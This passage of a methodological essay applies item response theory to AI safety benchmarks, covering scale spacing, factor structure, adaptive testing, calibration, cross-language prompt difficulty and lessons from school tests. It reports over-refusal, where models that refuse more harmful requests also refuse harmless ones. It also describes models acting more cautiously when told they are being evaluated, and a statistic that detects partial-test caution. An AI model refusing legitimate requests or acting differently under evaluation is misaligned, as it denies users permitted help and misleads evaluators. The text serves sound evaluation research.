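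The first condition fails if the intervention changes two traits at once. An intervention that garbles a model's writing can raise its safe rate, and the formula can represent that rise only as a change in θ, so the model appears safer when it has become less able. A single θ can also hide opposite changes, such as a model getting better at refusing requests about weapons but worse at refusing those about fraud. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be one trait.

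Each item's a and b must also stay the same after the intervention. For example, a test might have 100 items, all with a = 1 and b = 0, and an intervention might train a model on requests that closely resemble 20 of them. If the model starts at θ = 0 and afterwards refuses those 20 every time, but treats all other requests as before, its safe rate rises from 50% to 60%. That corresponds to a gain of 0.41 in θ, so the formula predicts that the safe rate on harder items at b = 2 will rise from 11.9% to 16.9%. The actual rate on those items would not change. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, meaning that two test-takers with the same general level have different chances of passing a particular item. Researchers can look for it by estimating the gain separately on different groups of items, which should give nearly equal gains if the theory holds.

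Estimating new item parameters from the treated models could hide the problem, because the 20 items would be estimated as easier. It is better to calibrate the items on other models and keep the parameters fixed. Even then, Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the parameters are specific to the models used for calibration, so parameters from large, fluent models may not suit a weak one.

Near-duplicate items make the calculated standard error too small. Test information is the sum of the information from each item only if responses are independent once θ is fixed, an assumption called local independence. Counting 20 requests in five wordings each as 100 items violates this assumption, as does counting repeated samples of one prompt as separate items.

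The fit of the curve is hardest to check near the floor. A common alternative to the logistic curve is the cumulative bell curve, and when suitably scaled the two never differ by much more than one percentage point. That difference hardly matters in the middle of the scale, but in the tail one curve can give 1.4% where the other gives 0.6%. For the model whose unsafe rate went from 4.7% to 1.8% or 11.9%, the harm and the benefit are equal on the logistic curve, but the harm is about 15% larger on the bell curve. The equality therefore depends on the choice of curve, though most of the apparent asymmetry disappears either way.

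Fitting the wrong model can also distort ability estimates, especially low ones. Domingue (2012), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, found that the Rasch model compresses estimates at lower abilities when it is applied to certain data that don't follow it, although the distortions were small in simulations of how schools use test scores.

### Does the latent scale have equal intervals?

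Even a perfect fit does not settle the spacing of the θ scale. We can stretch θ unevenly, keeping its order, and fit the data equally well as long as we change the curve to match. In the example with identical items, we could replace θ with e^θ and get the same probability for every response. The model would start at 20.1, rise to 54.6 after the helpful intervention and fall to 7.4 after the harmful one. The benefit would now be 34.5 units and the harm 12.7. Collecting more responses would not show which scale is right, because both give the same predictions.

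*Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) quotes Lord, who re-expressed θ on a nonlinear scale in 1975 and saw "no firm basis" for preferring the original. Ballou was writing about schools, where comparing how much different pupils learn requires a scale on which a five-point gain means the same everywhere. Comparing a helpful intervention with a harmful one requires the same kind of scale.

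Advocates of Rasch measurement reply that the data contain more than an order. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes their approach as a separate tradition committed to invariance: a measuring instrument must work the same way whichever items and people are involved. Their argument about spacing uses the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. It goes roughly like this:

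1. Model A is as likely to respond safely to an easy item as the safer model B is to a harder one. The step from A to B therefore makes up for the step between the items.
2. The same is true of models C and D on the same two items.
3. The steps from A to B and from C to D make up for the same change of items, so they are equal.
4. If every other pair of items leads to the same conclusion, the steps define a unit, and only the zero point and the size of the unit remain a matter of convention.

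Replacing θ with e^θ keeps the order of the models but makes those two steps unequal, so it discards information in the data. Step 4 can also fail, so the claim is testable.

Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, tried this on nine yes-or-no facts about 490 people released on parole in the United States, such as whether they had a history of drug use. They fitted the Rasch model with one program and used another to search all order-preserving transformations for the one that came closest to making a person's level and an item's easiness additive. The two programs' estimates for people correlated at 0.997, so the spacing was nearly the same even though the second program didn't assume the logistic curve. The overall fit looked good, but the easiness of six of the nine items differed significantly between people with low and high scores, which a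 Rasch scale does not allow.

Ballou accepts the mathematics of this reply but denies that using a Rasch model is enough to produce equal intervals. The responses must also have the required structure. Responses to real tests probably have it only approximately, and each test-taker gives too few responses for a strong check. Data that seem to have the right structure also lose it once guessing is included in the calculation, unless all items are equally easy to guess.

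Some have argued that only the one-parameter version can have equal intervals, because when curves cross, the order of the items differs between test-takers. Ballou thinks this goes too far, since an extension of the theory covers items that differ in discrimination. This matters for safety tests because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a model with equal discrimination did not fit any of their benchmarks.

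A scale can also have equal intervals and still measure something other than what people care about. On an American school test that its publisher scaled with item response theory in 1981, the average mathematics score rose by 186 points between first and second grade but by only 3 between ninth and tenth. Ballou doubts that these gains match what anyone means by learning. The scale is defined so that raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes the same gain in θ on a very easy item as on a very hard one. A safety researcher may feel that a model that learns to refuse subtle requests has achieved more than one that learns to refuse blatant ones, even if θ rises by the same amount for both.

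The psychologist Joel Michell doubts that psychological traits are quantities. According to *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, he argues that nobody can measure a trait before showing that it is quantitative, and that no area of traditional psychological testing has shown this. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, answer that researchers routinely test this assumption when they check a model's fit, but only together with the assumptions of a single trait and a particular curve. Scientists often have to test hypotheses this way. This is a fair defense of the method, but a good fit supports the assumptions jointly and not equal spacing by itself.

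Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, defends a further objection. If items separated test-takers perfectly, each test-taker would pass every item below a certain difficulty and fail every item above it, and the responses would give only an order. The information about distances comes from noise in the responses, so removing the noise would make the measurement worse. The objection has some bearing on language models, because evaluators often run them on settings that remove most of the randomness from their responses.

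The reasoning behind conjoint measurement helps us compare two interventions even if we doubt that θ has a natural unit. Suppose that after the helpful intervention, a model responds to subtle requests as safely as it used to respond to blatant ones. After the harmful intervention, it responds to blatant requests only as safely as it used to respond to subtle ones. Each intervention then offsets the effect of switching between blatant and subtle requests, so in that sense they are equally strong, whatever numbers we assign to the scale. This comparison relies on four safe rates, and the evidence is stronger if other pairs of easier and harder requests give the same result. But the rates have to be far enough from 0% and 100% for a difference to show.

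## What item response theory has found in safety benchmarks

In 2026, two groups applied item response theory to large safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 chat models, ranging from one billion to about a trillion parameters, on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Spagliardi and colleagues covered six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. Both groups fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, so each language model has one θ per benchmark.

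### More than one kind of safety

If all eight benchmarks measured the same trait, a model with a high θ on one would usually have a high θ on the others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between many scores. Across the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variance in θ, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

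| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, and OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a trained similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | a search for fixed phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. The models' θ on this benchmark correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with their θ on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, where a model scores well by refusing harmful requests. So models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

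A single "safety ability" is therefore misleading. If an intervention makes a model refuse more of everything, its θ rises on HarmBench and falls on OR-Bench-Hard. Either test alone is misleading, and the average of the two may not change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made such a blunt change with system prompts that told models they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. θ on HarmBench's direct requests rose by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise the safe rate on an item with a = 1 from 50% to 84%. They ran these prompts only on HarmBench, so the effect on refusals of harmless requests is unknown.

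The negative correlation comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. An intervention that makes a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones could improve both scores.

Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging makes the average more consistent. With the original scores, the ranking of models from 25 adaptively chosen items correlated at 0.79 with the ranking from the full HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard benchmarks. With OR-Bench-Hard reversed, the correlation was 0.96. But the reversed average measures strictness, so a model that refused every request would get the highest possible score.

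A single θ fitted across several benchmarks can even move in the wrong direction. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tracked models during training and at first fitted one θ across six benchmarks, five of which test knowledge or reasoning. Amber-6.7B became less truthful as training went on, but its estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general upward trend. The researchers switched to a separate θ for each benchmark.

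The names of the three safety factors may be misleading. Do-Not-Answer falls under truthfulness although it tests whether models decline harmful requests, and AdvBench falls under contextual harm although its requests are blatantly harmful. As the table shows, the three factors match three kinds of scoring exactly, which could explain both placements. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would show how much of the pattern comes from the models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries, not validated traits, and consider only the existence of at least two factors firmly established.

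Even one benchmark can measure several traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) fitted different statistical models to 81 language models' responses to HarmBench and used each to predict responses left out of the fit. The two-parameter model with a single θ gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of 62.5%. This rose to 77.3% with a separate θ for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text.

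However, a single θ with a guessing level for each item reached 72.5%, so extra traits aren't needed for much of the improvement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found evidence for a guessing level only on HarmBench. They suggest that a lenient judge gives some items a safe rate above zero for every model.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that one trait was enough to describe models' responses to MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Models that refused one category of harm usually refused the others. This is compatible with the HarmBench result, where sorting requests into seven subjects predicted responses hardly better than sorting them into three forms, so form seems to matter more than subject.

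### How much of the spread near the ceiling is real

Spagliardi and colleagues report that θ still separates models whose safe rates are almost equal. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 prompts written by people trying to provoke harmful responses, 67 of 77 models had safe rates above 95%. The θ values of those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with safe rates of 95.7% and 99.9% can be nearly five units apart.

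Most of that difference is already visible in the safe rates. They correspond to 43 unsafe responses versus 1, a gap that any statistical test would detect. The two rates are 3.8 units apart in log-odds, even without estimates of item difficulty. On every benchmark, the ranking by θ had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the ranking by safe rate. For these models, θ mostly expresses the same counts on a scale without a ceiling.

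Differences among the safest models are less certain. For a model with one unsafe response out of 1,000, the exact 95% interval for the unsafe rate runs from 0.003% to 0.56%. This interval is 5.4 units wide in log-odds, which is wider than the whole range from 1.19 to 6.06. A model with five unsafe responses would be 1.6 units less safe in log-odds than a model with one, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.22.

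The prior also affects the top of the range. Spagliardi and colleagues used a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, under which a θ above 6 has a probability of less than one in a billion. They don't report standard errors for individual models, but their formulas allow a rough calculation. If all items have the same discrimination a, the estimate is the θ at which:

expected unsafe responses = actual unsafe responses + θ/a

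When a = 1 and the model gives one unsafe response, the prior pulls the estimate of θ down to 6.06, where the expected number of unsafe responses is about seven. Without the prior, θ would be about 8.0. When a = 2, the expected number is four, and θ would be about 6.8 without the prior. The prior therefore reduces the spread.

The prior also makes the safest model look precisely measured. With a = 1, the paper's formula gives that model a standard error of 0.35, but without the prior it would be about 1.0. For the model with 43 unsafe responses, the standard error is about 0.15 with or without the prior. The difference between the two models is real, but the order of the models near the top depends on a few responses and on the prior.

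### Choosing items to suit the model

Adaptive testing, which psychologists developed for exams, gives each test-taker different items depending on their earlier answers. For a language model it works like this:

1. Start with an estimate of θ = 0.
2. Calculate how much information each unused item would provide at the current estimate, and choose the item with the most.
3. Give that item to the model and have the judge label the response.
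4. Estimate θ again from all the responses so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the test reaches a set number of items or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose all items have a = 1 and the prior is the same bell curve. The first item has difficulty 0, and an unsafe response moves the estimate to −0.40. The next item then has difficulty −0.40, and another unsafe response moves the estimate to −0.74. A model that keeps responding unsafely gets easier and easier items.

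Hofmann and colleagues tested this method, which they call Fluid Benchmarking. They estimated the item parameters from 102 finished models, then evaluated 467 checkpoints, or versions saved during training, of six other models. The earliest checkpoints are weak models that have learned almost nothing.

The table compares three methods. Rank error is how far apart a model's ranks were on two benchmarks that test the same skill. Fluctuation is the sum of all the ups and downs in the training curve, relative to the overall change.

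| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Random items, θ | 14.1 | 18.2 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, θ | 10.1 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |

Switching from accuracy to θ accounts for much of the reduction in rank error. Switching to θ and choosing items adaptively both reduced fluctuation on the 10-item test, but only choosing items adaptively did so on the 500-item test.

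As intended, early checkpoints got very easy items and later ones got harder items. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped one model's test at a set standard error, it needed about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway. Twenty items may be too few for the early checkpoints. The test used HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, but the two-parameter item response model has no guessing parameter, so it counts a lucky guess as evidence of ability. For a language model that mostly guesses, the true uncertainty is therefore larger than the calculated standard error.

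For safety benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues left ten models out of the calibration and measured how many adaptively selected items it took to reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of those models with a rank correlation of 0.90.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
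| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

The reduction in items ranges from 80% on SimpleSafetyTests to 99.9% on AirBench, but adaptive selection doesn't always beat random selection. On HarmBench, random items did just as well. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items reached the target, while more than 3,000 adaptive ones gave a correlation of only 0.82. Adaptive selection tends to help most when a few items have much higher discrimination than the rest.

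Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten adaptively selected items estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full scores, at 1% to 3% of the cost. The advantage over random selection shrank as tests got longer, and at 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

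These short tests are good at ranking models that differ widely, but they aren't precise enough to measure small changes in the unsafe rate. For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test of refusal strictness that reproduced the full score with a typical error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random items. A drop in the unsafe rate from 2% to 1% would be too small to detect with an error that large.

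A longer adaptive test could detect an intervention that halves a 2% unsafe rate if the item bank had suitable items. Halving the rate changes the log-odds by 0.7, and detecting that change with ordinary items takes about 2,300 responses per arm. About 130 responses per arm are enough if the intervention moves θ by 0.7 and each item has a = 1 and a 50% chance of a safe response. But adaptive testing can only select items already in the bank, and a benchmark on which a model is 98% safe may have few items hard enough for it.

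### What calibration leaves out

Researchers usually remove items at both ends of the scale when preparing the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues deleted items without usable responses and items on which all models got the same label, which reduced the set from 5,255 items to 5,067. For their fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues similarly removed items whose responses had a variance of 0.01 or less. With 29 to 82 models, a single differing response raises the variance above that threshold, so the rule removes exactly the items on which all the models agree.

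Deleting such items does no harm when researchers only want to rank the same models, but it can hide damage from an intervention. Suppose every calibration model refuses a direct request for bomb-making instructions, and an intervention later causes another model to comply. The full benchmark would record the failure, but the reduced one would miss it because the request was deleted.

Researchers also remove easy items from capability tests. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated items on more than 3,000 models and dropped every item with an average accuracy above 95%. They also excluded models below the 0.1st percentile of ability, because scores near zero made the fit unstable. The ability cutoff removes only a few models, but the dropped items are the ones most likely to show differences between very weak models.

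Hofmann and colleagues describe the same problem at the top of the scale. All items that none of the 102 calibration models solved get the same maximum difficulty, so they can't be ranked against each other until a better model solves some of them.

Weak models are also scarce in the calibration data. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, only Llama 3.2 1B has about a billion parameters, and only a handful of others have four billion or fewer. Models like GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, are far below this range. The estimated difficulties therefore mostly reflect how fluent models respond, and garbled responses may follow a different pattern.

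When item parameters are estimated from few models of any kind, the items that appear most discriminating appear so partly by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated those items again in the other. Without a prior on the item parameters, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench because of regression to the mean. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

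These losses matter because an item's information depends on the square of its discrimination. An item that keeps 68% of its discrimination provides at most about 46% of the expected information about a model whose θ equals the item's difficulty, and the true standard error is about 1.5 times the calculated one. If the item keeps only 28%, the true standard error is more than 3.5 times the calculated one.

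Testing more models would reduce the uncertainty of item parameters, but slowly. In the simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), it shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many. It was largest when each response was a yes or no, and smaller when the data were probabilities.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that a large calibration can give consistent item difficulties, with estimates from two separate groups of 500 models correlating at 0.992. However, only 869 of the 1,000 models were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of model family and size. Safety studies have the same kind of overlap. For example, the 61 test-takers in Zhang and colleagues' study were 16 models run at up to four randomness settings.

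### How precisely θ describes a weak model

Neither of the two 2026 studies reports standard errors for its weakest models, but they can be estimated roughly because precision depends on a model's safe rate and not directly on its capability. On 1,000 identical items with a discrimination of 1 and no prior, the standard error is 0.08 for a model with an 80% safe rate and 1.0 for one with a 99.9% safe rate. On tests where most models give safe responses to most items, estimates are therefore most precise for the less safe models.

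For a weak model, uncertainty about what θ means is often larger than its standard error. GPT-2 Small's safe rate on HarmBench was 99% or 13%, depending on whether responses that neither comply nor openly refuse count as safe. On 400 identical items with a = 1 and b = 0, these rates give θ estimates of about +4.6 (standard error 0.5) and −1.9 (standard error 0.15). The 6.5-unit difference is far larger than either standard error. Spagliardi and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it got the judge's highest safety rating, so their θ for such a model would depend on how the judge rated unhelpful nonsense.

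A model's inability to answer WMDP questions directly raises its θ, because wrong answers count as safe. The questions are multiple-choice and cover biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. A model that knows nothing and guesses among four options gets a safe rate of about 75%, which is roughly the ceiling for models that answer as well as they can. Many weak models could be near that ceiling, although Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that WMDP is less prone to a ceiling because no model scored above 95%.

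A person-fit statistic might help identify weak models whose θ has little meaning. It compares a model's responses with the pattern expected at its θ and flags models that fail easy items but pass hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to find models that had been told to behave cautiously on only part of a test. In every variant, it caught at least 80% of these runs at a 10% false-alarm rate. They did not test whether it also flags weak models whose safe responses depend on which requests confuse them, but such models could produce a similarly odd pattern.

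### Items that work differently for different groups

Comparing θ between two groups assumes that each item is equally hard for both. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption across languages. They gave MultiJail's prompts to 16 closed models in up to four settings each, with ten responses per prompt and language, for a total of 1.9 million responses. They then extended the two-parameter model:

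P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here α is the prompt's discrimination and β is its difficulty in English. δ is the change in a particular model's safety in another language, and γ is how much harder that language is in general. τ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in that language, and a large τ indicates differential item functioning.

For example, a prompt with α = 1 and β = 0 has a safe rate of 73% in English for models at θ = 1. If Swahili is harder by 0.3 in general and δ is zero, the expected safe rate in Swahili is 67%. If the actual rate is 40%, τ is about 1.1.

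The responses alone can't separate γ from τ. If every prompt has a lower safe rate in Swahili, either the language is harder in general or each prompt happens to be harder in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to work nearly the same way in all ten languages, and set τ close to zero for those prompts. Each anchor needed a safe rate between 5% and 95%, because prompts outside that range provide too little information to compare.

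They tested this procedure on simulated data where they knew which prompts were affected. When half of the prompts were affected, some becoming harder and some easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors were affected prompts. When all the affected prompts became harder, the share rose to 60%, which is worse than choosing at random. When the mix of prompts becoming harder and easier was like the one they estimated from their real data, the share was 27%.

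Comparing weak and strong models in the same way could be misleading. If half of a benchmark's requests are too complicated for a weak model to understand, they could all shift in the same direction, and the procedure might choose many of them as anchors. Also, if a model is near the floor or ceiling, few prompts may have safe rates between 5% and 95%.

Severe mistranslations were common among the most extreme values of τ, although translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall. For example, a prompt about how to hot-wire a car had a τ of 8.2 in Bengali, where the translation asked how to warm up a car. Models presumably answered because the question sounded harmless, so their lower safe rate on this prompt doesn't show that they were less safe in Bengali.

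Zhang and colleagues also found that 22 of the 61 model configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. To rule out misunderstanding as the cause, they had another model check Grok's responses in English and three less common languages, and it found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2%. But the check counted every refusal of a harmful request as a sign of understanding, so it would miss a model that refuses a request it hasn't understood. This is a bigger concern for small models, since the four smallest that Nawal and colleagues tested often failed to understand harmful requests in languages with little text on the web.

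Item parameters in capability benchmarks also change with language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), the difficulty rankings of the same items in two languages correlated at only about 0.5 on average, and discrimination was even less stable. Item parameters estimated in one language are therefore a poor basis for adaptive testing in another.

An item can also appear to work differently between groups because θ combines several traits. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, matching them within three bands of overall θ. Some items still showed a difference between the developers. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers instead matched models on the relevant kind of request, such as requests for copyrighted text. Each band had fewer than four Anthropic models on average, so the comparison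 can't rule out real differences between the developers on particular subjects.

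## Adding items suited to the bottom of the scale

Adaptive testing can't help if the easiest item in a bank has a difficulty of −1 and a language model sits at θ = −4. The model's chance of a safe response to that item is 4.7%, so with a discrimination of 1 the item provides 0.045 units of information, less than a fifth of what an item at −4 would provide. The other items in the bank provide even less, so the only remedy is to write easier ones. But scores on the new items can't be compared with the old scores until both sets of items are placed on the same scale, a process called linking.

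### How linking works

If researchers give a new test only to weak models and fit an item response model to the responses, the zero point of θ will be the average weak model. To find out where that lies on the old scale, they need items that appear in both tests:

1. Keep some old items, with known difficulties, in the new test.
2. Give the new test to the weak models and estimate the difficulty of every item from their responses.
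3. For each shared item, subtract the new difficulty from the old one. The result is the shift between the two scales.
4. Drop any shared item whose shift is far from the others.
5. Average the remaining shifts, and add the result to the difficulty of every new item and to the θ of every weak model.

| Shared item | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
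| A | −2.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| B | −1.5 | 1.6 | −3.1 |
| C | −1.0 | 1.9 | −2.9 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.4 |

Items A to C each give a shift of about −3, so a new item with a difficulty of −0.5 belongs at −3.5 on the old scale. Item D is much easier for the weak models than expected from the other three, perhaps because its wording confuses them and they produce nothing harmful. Including it would change the average shift to −2.6 and misplace every new item by 0.4. Using more shared items would reduce this kind of error, but collecting more responses to the new items would not, because the error moves them all by the same amount.

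If the two scales also differ in unit, the conversion is old = A × new + B. A is the standard deviation of the shared items' old difficulties divided by that of their new ones, and B makes the average of their converted difficulties equal the average of their old ones. Converting the new discriminations to the old scale means dividing them by A.

Shared items must also be informative for both groups. If the weak models respond safely to only 1% of them, the estimates of the items' difficulty on the new scale are mostly guesswork. This problem is easier to solve with language models than with schoolchildren, because a model can take every item in both tests, while a child can answer questions for only about an hour. A model that scores in the middle range on both tests can then link them.

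### Puerto Rico and the US mathematics test

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US federal test, reports mathematics results on a 0–500 scale. Students in Puerto Rico's schools first took it in 2003, in Spanish. According to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Technical Report of the NAEP Mathematics Assessment in Puerto Rico* (2007), fourth-graders there left 25% of answers blank, compared with 7% nationally, and earned 27% of the available credit on an average question, compared with 54% nationally. They averaged 34% on multiple-choice questions with four or five options, not far above what guessing would give.

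The officials first tried to improve the test without making the questions easier. For 2005 they improved the translation, gave pupils 20 more minutes, and told them to move on when they were stuck. On questions used in both years, blank answers in fourth grade fell from 25% to 11%, but the average score rose by only about two percentage points. The officials also tried removing the questions that gave odd results in Puerto Rico, about 30% of the total. This changed Puerto Rico's results by two to three points on the 500-point scale. It could not make them much more precise, because it added no easier questions.

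According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Assessment of Mathematics in Puerto Rico*, the statisticians still could not produce a stable comparison with 2005 after the 2007 round. They skipped the full test in 2009 and did research instead. The plan for one study, described in the National Center for Education Statistics' *2010 Puerto Rico Cognitive Interview Study* (2009), was to have 150 to 160 pupils work through questions aloud, to find out whether they understood the wording and had been taught the topic. The statisticians concluded from the research that the test mostly required skills the pupils didn't have.

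The officials added new questions on simpler skills in 2011. Pupils in Puerto Rico and on the mainland answered both the new questions and ordinary ones, so that the new questions could be linked to the existing scale. The officials did this again in 2013 before publishing anything.

The new sections made it possible to compare results over time. The first comparison, between 2011 and 2013, found no significant change. Every round since has included the new sections, and the National Center for Education Statistics' *Puerto Rico Mathematics Studies* reports a higher fourth-grade average for 2024 than for 2022, so the scale can now register an improvement.

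Adding easier items did not make the results from 2003 to 2007 comparable with later ones. AI evaluators can avoid this problem by running an old model again if they still have its weights. The most quoted figures also still had a floor effect. In 2013, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Fourth- and Eighth-Grade Students in Puerto Rico Fall Short in Mathematics*, 89% of fourth-graders and 95% of eighth-graders were below "Basic", the lowest of the three achievement levels. The average fourth-grader was 32 points below Basic. Pupils could improve a good deal without changing those percentages much.

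### What easier items gain and lose

The best measurements of the effects of easier items come from an experiment that preceded the Puerto Rican questions. For *Study of the Feasibility of a NAEP Mathematics Accessible Block Alternative* (DeStefano and Johnson, 2013), panels of mathematicians and teachers rewrote existing blocks of questions. The panels classified each change by whether it affected the mathematics, such as requiring fewer steps, or only the presentation, such as plainer wording. Most of the rewritten fourth-grade questions had both kinds of change.

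About 3,500 pupils in each of two grades then took one of eight booklets. Each booklet contained two blocks of questions. The easier blocks were paired with each other and with ordinary blocks, but no easier block was paired with the block it came from. These overlaps, together with data from the previous year's test, put all the questions on one scale.

In fourth grade, the share of correct answers rose from 46% to 77% on one block and from 48% to 85% on the other. The rewritten questions had about the same discrimination and guessing levels as the originals, and all fit the existing scale. The table shows the standard error of a fourth-grader's score at three points in the ability distribution.

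| Booklet | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two original blocks | 18.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Two easier blocks | 10.8 | 12.6 | 24.7 |
| Average of all eight booklets | 14.2 | 10.2 | 10.8 |

These standard errors mean the easier booklet provided almost three times as much information about pupils near the bottom, but less than a sixth as much about pupils near the top. Replacing a test's items with easier ones therefore moves the imprecision from the bottom of the scale to the top. A mixture, as in the last row, loses little precision at the top and recovers about half of the loss at the bottom.

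Easier items can also allow a test to include people it previously excluded. In a small 2008 pilot, pupils who would normally have been excluded from NAEP correctly answered about half of the questions in an easier block. The American Institutes for Research (2013) describes a later study that gave such pupils a booklet of the questions first used in Puerto Rico.

Adding easier questions raises the share of correct answers, but it should not raise θ, which accounts for item difficulty. Members of the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees NAEP, raised the concern in 2014 that easier questions would inflate scores, according to the board's *Inside NAEP*. In a direct check in 2015, five countries randomly assigned fourth-graders to the regular version of TIMSS, an international mathematics test, or to an easier one. The scaled scores were nearly the same, SCOPE's *It is time to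 examine low performance in learning assessments* reports.

The same result slightly weakens the case for easier tests, since it means the regular test had worked fairly well without them. This is partly because the TIMSS statisticians use background data on each pupil to estimate differences among those who got everything wrong. That works for national averages, but for a language model it would mean guessing the model's safety from its size or developer.

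### Two repairs that only partly worked

PISA for Development is a version of the OECD's international school test for low- and middle-income countries, with a scale that extends to lower levels of performance. One part tested young people who were not in school. The OECD's *Scaling and Population Modelling Outcomes for Cognitive Data* reports their results only as broad levels, because the data had quality problems and the measurement uncertainty was large.

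In Senegal, 3% of respondents reached Level 1a in mathematics, 20% Level 1b and 39% Level 1c. A scale that ended at Level 1a would have grouped those at Levels 1b and 1c with everyone below them. But in Paraguay, only about a quarter of respondents reached at least Level 1c, so the extended scale still didn't go low enough for the other three-quarters.

The Early Grade Reading Assessment has had the most severe floor of all. An adult tests one child at a time, and as RTI International's *Development and Pilot Testing of Additional Subtasks for the Early Grade Reading Assessment* explains, the test is a collection of separate tasks. In the main one, the child reads a short passage aloud. An easier one asks for the sounds of single letters. Both stop if the child gets nothing right in the first line. *Learning to Read in a Local Language in Uganda* gives results for three languages:

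| Language | Read no word, Grade 1 | Read no word, Grade 4 | Nonreaders who gave no letter sound | Best readers who gave no letter sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganda | 89.8% | 23.7% | 46.8% | 3.2% |
| Lango | 97.3% | 25.3% | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| Runyankore-Rukiga | 87.4% | 21.0% | 29.7% | 3.5% |

(The last two columns combine both grades. The best readers finished the passage and understood it.)

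The passage can't distinguish among nine out of ten first-graders. The letter task can, since 43% to 70% of the nonreaders knew at least one sound. In Ganda and Runyankore-Rukiga, the letter task behaves like an easier version of the passage, because almost everyone who reads well passes it. In Lango, a quarter of the best readers failed it, so it must partly measure something else there. Another task, splitting spoken words into sounds, reversed the order of two groups in Lango, where 9.8% of beginning readers scored zero, compared with 3.4% of nonreaders. The study also doesn't put the tasks on a common scale, so its results don't show how far one nonreader is ahead of another.

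Ardington (2025), in *Tracking Foundational Learning through a Zero-Word Reading Indicator*, proposes using the floor as a measure by tracking the share of children who can't read a single word. This works for groups, as the fall in that share between Grades 1 and 4 shows, but only if every child attempts the task. One large household survey let younger children try a reading passage only after they had read three practice sentences perfectly. In The Gambia, 37% of second-graders failed this screening, and nobody recorded whether they could read any words. Evaluators who screen out weak models before a safety test lose the same kind of information.

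### Making safety items easier or harder

Some weak models, such as TinyLlama on AirBench, rarely act safely. Easier items for such a model are requests that are more obviously harmful. A request to "draft a notice asking customers to confirm their account details" might become "write an email that tricks people into sending me their bank passwords so I can rob them".

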